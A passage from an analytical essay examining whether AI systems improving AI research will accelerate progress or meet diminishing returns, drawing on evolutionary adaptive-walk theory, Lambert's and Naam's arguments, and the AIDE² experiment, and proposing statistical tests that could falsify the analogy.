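Part of the case depends on the choice of axes. Each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of ECI points, so steady progress in points requires exponentially more compute almost by definition. The same progress looks exponential when we plot it as time horizons. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons before fitting its curves, so an exponential curve on its chart would mean the logarithm grows exponentially. A flat or bending line on one of these charts is therefore poor evidence that returns are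 diminishing in any sense that matters for research.

The claim that the loop is too weak depends much less on the choice of axes, because the units of capability cancel out of the threshold. Someone could accept the objection to the charts and still agree with Naam about the loop.

METR's later findings are a more serious problem for Naam's estimate of a weak loop, made in September 2026, when he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it has made progress about 60 per cent faster, well above the 11 to 25 per cent that a loop as weak as Naam's could produce. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, with a product of about 0.56, also implies a stronger loop, though still below the threshold. But Naam's figure could still be right if much of AI's contribution came from running more copies, or if the true acceleration is near the bottom of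 METR's range.

### Lambert's frictions and the complexity brake

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to AI development but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without harming anything else. Fisher expected improvements to become rarer for a similar reason, since a change that helps one ability can damage others. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

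Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents at once. Agents built on the same model tend to have similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Lambert applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If only 90 per cent of a project can run in parallel, ten agents make it 5.3 times faster and a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, but no number of agents can make it more than ten times faster. Managers also have to decide who gets the computing power, and Lambert does not expect better models to remove that bottleneck.

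Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen used the term "complexity brake" for the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. One piece of evidence for it is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But the total number of patents can rise while patents per person fall, just as Anthropic's progress per year can rise while its progress per hour of work falls.

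Amdahl's law has a similar weakness as a forecast, because its limit applies only while the share of work that cannot run in parallel stays fixed. If better models learned to choose tasks and combine results, that share would shrink. Reducing it from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would raise the maximum speedup from 10-fold to 50-fold. Lambert could reply that models are worst at this kind of judgement, and METR's finding that no AI-designed test was useful supports this.

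Interconnects also warns that the early part of every S-shaped curve feels like an exponential. This is true, and the difference is hard to measure because a standard S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only about 10 per cent below the exponential it started on. But the curve's percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, whereas the growth rate of AI capability seems to have risen.

A series of S-curves could still produce the recent acceleration, with each new one starting before the last flattens out. Lambert describes AI progress in much this way, with larger models in 2023, then reasoning models, and now the automation of routine work. The disagreement is then about whether AI systems can start the next curve themselves. Lambert expects them to be excellent at improving approaches that people have already found, but not at finding new kinds of AI to build. METR's interviews at Anthropic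 are broadly consistent with this as a description of late 2026, apart from the signs of life. If this remains true, the pace of progress will continue to depend on how often people find new dimensions for improvement, however quickly AI exhausts the old ones.

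## Tests that would falsify the analogy

Progress at Anthropic sped up while its models, staff, spending and methods were all changing. This is a poor test of the analogy between AI development and an adaptive walk, because people who accept the analogy can explain the speedup as easily as people who reject it. A better test would state in advance which results the analogy rules out, then change one thing at a time. The evolutionary models suggest at least five predictions that experiments could contradict.

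| Prediction | What to measure | Result that would count against it | Result that would prove nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At constant effort, steps shrink by a roughly constant percentage | The gain from each accepted change, with the same budget for every step | Steps stay level or grow over a long series | Gains in benchmark points shrink as the score nears 100 per cent |
| The success rate falls as the remaining gap closes | The share of attempts that help, with the same improver and changes of the same size | The share stays level while the system improves greatly | The share stays level because the improver switched to smaller changes |
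| The same improvement helps a stronger system less | The effect of one fixed change on weak and strong systems | Most changes help strong systems at least as much | One change suits one system unusually well |
| More interacting components lower the success rate | The share of standard edits that help in loosely and tightly connected versions of one system | The tightly connected version is at least as easy to improve | A model with more weights is easier to improve |
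| Later improvers do not restore the gains lost to a harder target | The gains of successive improvers on successive targets, with equal budgets | Gains hold steady or grow from one generation to the next | Gains hold steady or grow while budgets also grow |

The NanoGPT speedrun shows why a test needs to hold effort constant. After an early decline, its gains per record held steady for 56 records. This would be strong evidence against shrinking steps if every record had taken the same effort, but nobody controlled for it.

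Success rates are easier to test. In the earlier example of Fisher's model with 100 traits, 31 per cent of changes help at a distance of 1 and 16 per cent at a distance of 0.5. About 125 attempts at each distance would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Nobody knows how far a real AI system is from its optimum, but researchers could compare earlier and later versions of the same system. Planting a known number of faults in a good system would be a poor test, because the success rate would have to fall as the improver repaired them.

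Unreliable tests can hide a falling success rate. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of useless changes. If only 2 per cent of changes help and all of them pass, the measured success rate is about 7 per cent, and seven in ten of the changes that pass are useless. The measured rate can't fall below about 5 per cent, however rare real improvements become.

Researchers can test for diminishing returns by applying the same improvement to weak and strong systems, but noise can make diminishing returns appear where there are none. A system whose starting score is low by chance looks weaker than it is and seems to gain more. One remedy is to measure each starting score twice, using one measurement to rank the systems and the other to calculate the gains. Biologists have the same problem. *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus* reports that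 39 of 42 pairs of mutations in a rich environment, and all 13 pairs in a poor one, gave less benefit together than the sum of their separate benefits. Mutations with larger benefits lost more of their value when combined, and correcting for measurement error made this pattern slightly stronger. In AI tests, the systems should also use equal computing power, since some algorithmic gains grow with scale.

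To test the effect of interactions, researchers could build two versions of a harness that do the same job equally well. The components would exchange information only through fixed interfaces in one version, and would share memory and settings in the other. The same improver would propose the same kinds of edit to both. *CoEvoBench* found that weights trained under one harness often work badly with another, which shows that weights and harness interact, but not that the interaction makes improvements rarer.

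### A grid of improvers and targets

The prediction about later improvers matters most, because it concerns what is special about recursive self-improvement. To test it, a laboratory could keep several generations of both improvers and targets, and have every improver work on every target with the same budget.

The figures in the imaginary results below are percentage gains in algorithmic efficiency. Improver 1 gains 20, 10 and 5 per cent on the three targets in every case, so the targets get harder for it at the same rate in each. The cases differ only in the later improvers' gains.

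| Case | Improver | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted landscape | 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| | 2 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| | 3 | 32 | 13 | 5 |
| Improvers that keep pace | 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| | 2 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| | 3 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Accelerating gains | 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| | 2 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| | 3 | 180 | 90 | 45 |

Normally each improver works only on its own generation's target, so the historical record would contain only three of the nine figures in each case. These would be 20, 12 and 5 for the exhausted landscape, 20, 20 and 20 for improvers that keep pace, and 20, 30 and 45 for accelerating gains.

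The other six figures show why the record looks as it does. On the exhausted landscape, improver 3 gains 32 per cent on target 1, so it is better than improver 1, yet it does no better than improver 1 on target 3. If it had gained only 20 per cent on target 1, the decline might have meant that the improvers had stopped getting better, and target 3 could still have had plenty of room to improve. Similarly, a steady record of 20, 20 and 20 could mean that each improver was twice as able as the last and each target twice as hard, or that neither had changed.

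*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that the slope of a benchmark curve can't show whether progress amplifies itself, and that existing data do not separate the strength of feedback from the growing difficulty of research. The grid would separate these two effects, because each column compares improvers on the same target and each row compares targets for the same improver.

Equal budgets are hard to arrange. A later model may cost more per word of output, so comparing models at equal spending would differ from comparing them at equal output. It may also work faster, so its gain per day could rise while its gain per dollar stayed the same. Researchers should therefore record money, computing power, human hours and elapsed time separately.

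Later improvers may also have seen the solutions in their training data. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns successive NanoGPT records into a series of tasks, in which an agent starts from one record and tries to match the speed of the next. These tasks would make convenient targets. The agents it tested, which used DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, struggled even when given a description of what had changed between the two records. But the records are public, and a later model that had trained on them would do very well on old targets and much less well on new ones. An exhausted landscape would produce the same pattern, so the targets would need to be private, or at least newer than every improver's training data.

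*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests two useful controls. The first keeps the original improver while the rest of the system develops. If the updated improver does better than this control, revising the improver helped. The second keeps the updated improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs, which tests whether that knowledge produced the gain.

Outsiders could run a small grid on a harness, but only AI companies could run one on their most advanced models. Cunningham and colleagues have suggested figures that companies could feasibly publish instead, including the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. These figures would improve estimates of the feedback, but outsiders would still have to assume that past research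 trends also apply to AI researchers.

### One column of the grid

The closest existing experiment is the "ignition test" by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², uses one research agent to rewrite the harness of another. It grades each rewrite by how well the new agent performs on AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps the rewrite if its grade beats the previous best. In the eight-day main run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

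Engineers had developed AIDE-human, the agent that proposed these rewrites, over two years. In the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues checked whether one of the new agents could propose better ones. Their target was AIDE-47, the best agent from the first 50 steps. They let AIDE-human improve it in three runs of 50 steps, and let AIDE-47 improve a copy of itself in another three. This is one column of the grid, with a producer and its successor as the two improvers.

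The average final grades were 0.782 for AIDE-human and 0.780 for AIDE-47. AIDE-47 approached its final grade after about 20 steps and AIDE-human after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the results inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

An experiment with three runs per condition has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between conditions only if the difference is about three times the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with the same probability takes about 17 runs per condition. A grid of three improvers and three targets has nine cells, so it would need 153 runs. If a 50-step run takes about four days, the grid would take roughly 600 days of running time, though many runs could happen at once. Researchers could use fewer runs by testing for trends across whole rows and columns, but the grid would still be expensive.

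Even a successful ignition test would cover only the harness, since the language models in AIDE² stayed the same. It also matters whether the improved system is used to make further improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) counts a revision as contributing to recursive improvement only if the system keeps it and uses it to produce later successors.

### The recursive gain criterion

Unlike the grid, Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement tests whether the next improvement is easier for each successor than it was for the system that produced it, which Sunehag calls "positive recursive gain". A successor can show this by needing less work for an equal gain or by gaining more on an equal budget, provided both systems have access to the same amount of outside information. Each improvement must also be relative to the system that made it, because reaching a fixed standard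 can become easier while improving on the latest system becomes harder.

In the grid, this means comparing improver 1 on target 1 with improver 2 on target 2, and so on. Only the accelerating case passes, because its gains rise from 20 to 30 to 45 per cent. Improvers that keep pace fail, even though each is twice as good as its predecessor on any given target. The standard is demanding, but it suits the question of whether improvement is getting easier. The grid also shows why a case passes or fails.

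The criterion also limits how many times successors can make equally large improvements, each with less work than the last. If work consists of whole steps and the first improvement takes 100 of them, the work can fall at most 99 times. A longer chain has to make larger improvements or use more outside information.

A system can pass the criterion and still show diminishing returns of another kind. In Sunehag's worked example, a program searches an unsorted list of four-digit binary words. Each search makes the next one easier by leaving part of the list better organised. Every round makes two more words quick to find, and the rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. Each successor therefore makes the same improvement with less work, but the savings shrink from 137 instructions to 73 to 41.

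For AI development, the result may depend on whether we count human hours or machine computation. If AI agents take over coding from researchers, an improvement may need fewer human hours but more computation. Sunehag therefore measures the two separately. When an improver's results vary from run to run, Sunehag compares the budgets that the two systems need to reach the same success rate.

### How many steps are enough

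A short series of steps can't show what pattern shrinking gains follow. Suppose one project gains 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 points, falling by 20 per cent each time. Another gains 10, 7.1, 5.8, 5 and 4.5, where each gain is 10 divided by the square root of the step number. The two look similar so far, but at step 20 the first project gains 0.14 points and the second gains 2.2. If these patterns continue, the first project can never gain more than 50 points in total, while the second's total has no limit.

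Researchers need to observe many steps even to detect that the steps are shrinking. The table gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of finding a decline that is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, if step sizes scatter around the trend in an exponential distribution and researchers fit a straight line to their logarithms.

| Real decline per step | Steps needed | Size of the last step, compared with the first |
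|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 4% |
| 10% | 25 | 8% |
| 5% | 39 | 14% |
| 2% | 73 | 23% |

Rapid declines need fewer steps, but the gains soon become too small to measure. AIDE² accepted seven changes in its longest series, far too few for any row of the table.

Orr's theory also predicts that the sizes of all the steps across many walks should follow a roughly exponential distribution. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) shows how difficult this is to check. In its simulations, samples of 100 or fewer were too small to rule out a power law, even when the data came from an exponential or lognormal distribution (in a lognormal distribution, the logarithms follow a bell curve). The difference matters because under a power law a few very large steps can account for much of the total progress.

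A rough calculation suggests that if step sizes were exponential and measured perfectly, the standard comparison would need about 100 steps to favour the exponential over the lognormal 95 per cent of the time. It would need about 270 for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Power laws and lognormals are even harder to tell apart. The same paper examined 24 sets of real data, from city populations to the intensity of wars, and could rule out a lognormal for only one. Even the NanoGPT speedrun, with 77 records, is too short for most of these comparisons.

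Small improvements are also likely to be missing from the data, because developers don't notice or don't report them. Biologists deal with this in two ways. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* measures each benefit relative to the smallest one observed, which leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme* repeats the analysis with several minimum sizes to check whether the result changes. AI researchers could do both with a log of accepted changes.

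### How choosing the best candidate distorts the results

An improver that tests many candidates and keeps the best will usually overestimate its gain, because luck probably raised the winner's score. Suppose each round produces ten candidates, all exactly one point better than the current system, and test scores have a standard error of two points. On average, the best of the ten scores 3.1 points above its true level, so the first round appears to gain 4.1 points. Later winners' scores are inflated by the same amount on average, but each is compared with the previous winner's inflated score, so every later round appears to gain only one point. Selection alone therefore makes returns appear to fall steeply after the first round, even though the real gain is one point every time.

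Luck can also produce a series of apparent improvements. If AIDE²'s original agent and its 99 rewrites had all been equally good, random differences in their grades would still have produced about four new bests on average, and seven or more in about one run in nine. The main run had seven, and two other complete runs had two and four, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement.

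The timing of the new bests is better evidence. Chance alone would produce most of them early and only about 1.5 after step 20. In the main run, five of the seven came after step 20, though choosing the cut-off after seeing the data can exaggerate this kind of evidence.

The best evidence comes from tests that played no part in the selection. Srikanth and colleagues tried the agents on four other benchmarks, and both AIDE-47 and the final agent, AIDE-85, beat the original on all of them, so the system had clearly improved. But AIDE-47 did better than AIDE-85 on two of the four, so it is much less clear that the last two accepted rewrites were improvements in general. To measure the size of steps properly, researchers would have to test every accepted version on new tasks, not just the final one. Even then, these tests would not undo a wrong decision, because a bad rewrite accepted by luck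 becomes the starting point for all later rewrites.

### Whether the analogy can fail

A defender of the analogy could explain away any of these results. If gains hold steady, the defender can say that the peak is moving. If they grow, the defender can say that the system has found new dimensions or that the distribution of improvements has a heavy tail. Evolutionary theory contains models with shrinking, steady and growing gains, so a defender who chooses the model after seeing the results can never be wrong. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* makes the general point that a family of curves with enough adjustable parameters will almost always fit better.

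This objection defeats the general claim that AI development is an adaptive walk, but it is much weaker against a claim that specifies the landscape. Biologists have rejected several such specific claims. For example, Rokyta and colleagues ruled out an exponential tail for their virus, and the yeast experiments conflict with Fisher's model. In John and Seetharaman's simulations, each kind of tail produced its usual pattern of gains whether mutations were rare or dozens of new mutants appeared in every generation. Someone who has predicted a truncated tail therefore can't attribute growing gains to the number of parallel attempts.

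The usual excuses for why gains have not shrunk can also be tested. If a moving peak kept the gains steady, they should start to shrink when researchers hold the tasks, hardware and budget fixed. If a new dimension revived progress, work confined to the old dimensions should still show shrinking gains. For example, if reasoning models opened a new dimension, gains should shrink for an improver that works only on models that answer immediately. If they don't, the new dimension did not keep progress going.

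Critics of the analogy have just as much freedom. Someone who expects acceleration can blame any slowdown on a weak improver, a small budget or a bad benchmark. Both sides would therefore have to agree on several things before the experiment:

- **Landscape.** Does it have one fixed peak or many, and what kind of tail do the improvements have?
- **Steps.** A step could be a single edit, a submitted record or a whole generation of models.
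- **Scale.** The logarithm of the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance would avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores.
- **Budget.** They need limits on money, computing power, human help and time, and a rule for counting failed attempts.
- **Exceptions.** They should say what would count as a moved peak or a new dimension, and let someone who has not seen the gains decide whether it has happened.
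- **Stopping point.** They should fix the number of steps and the size of the trend that would settle the question.

A defender of the analogy might predict, for example, that gains measured on new tasks will shrink by an average of at least 5 per cent per edit over the next 40 accepted edits to a particular harness, with the tasks, language model and budget per edit held fixed. If the gains stayed level, the prediction would be wrong, and discovering a new dimension afterwards would not change that. The defender could still believe that other AI systems behave like adaptive walks, but would have to make a new prediction for each of them.
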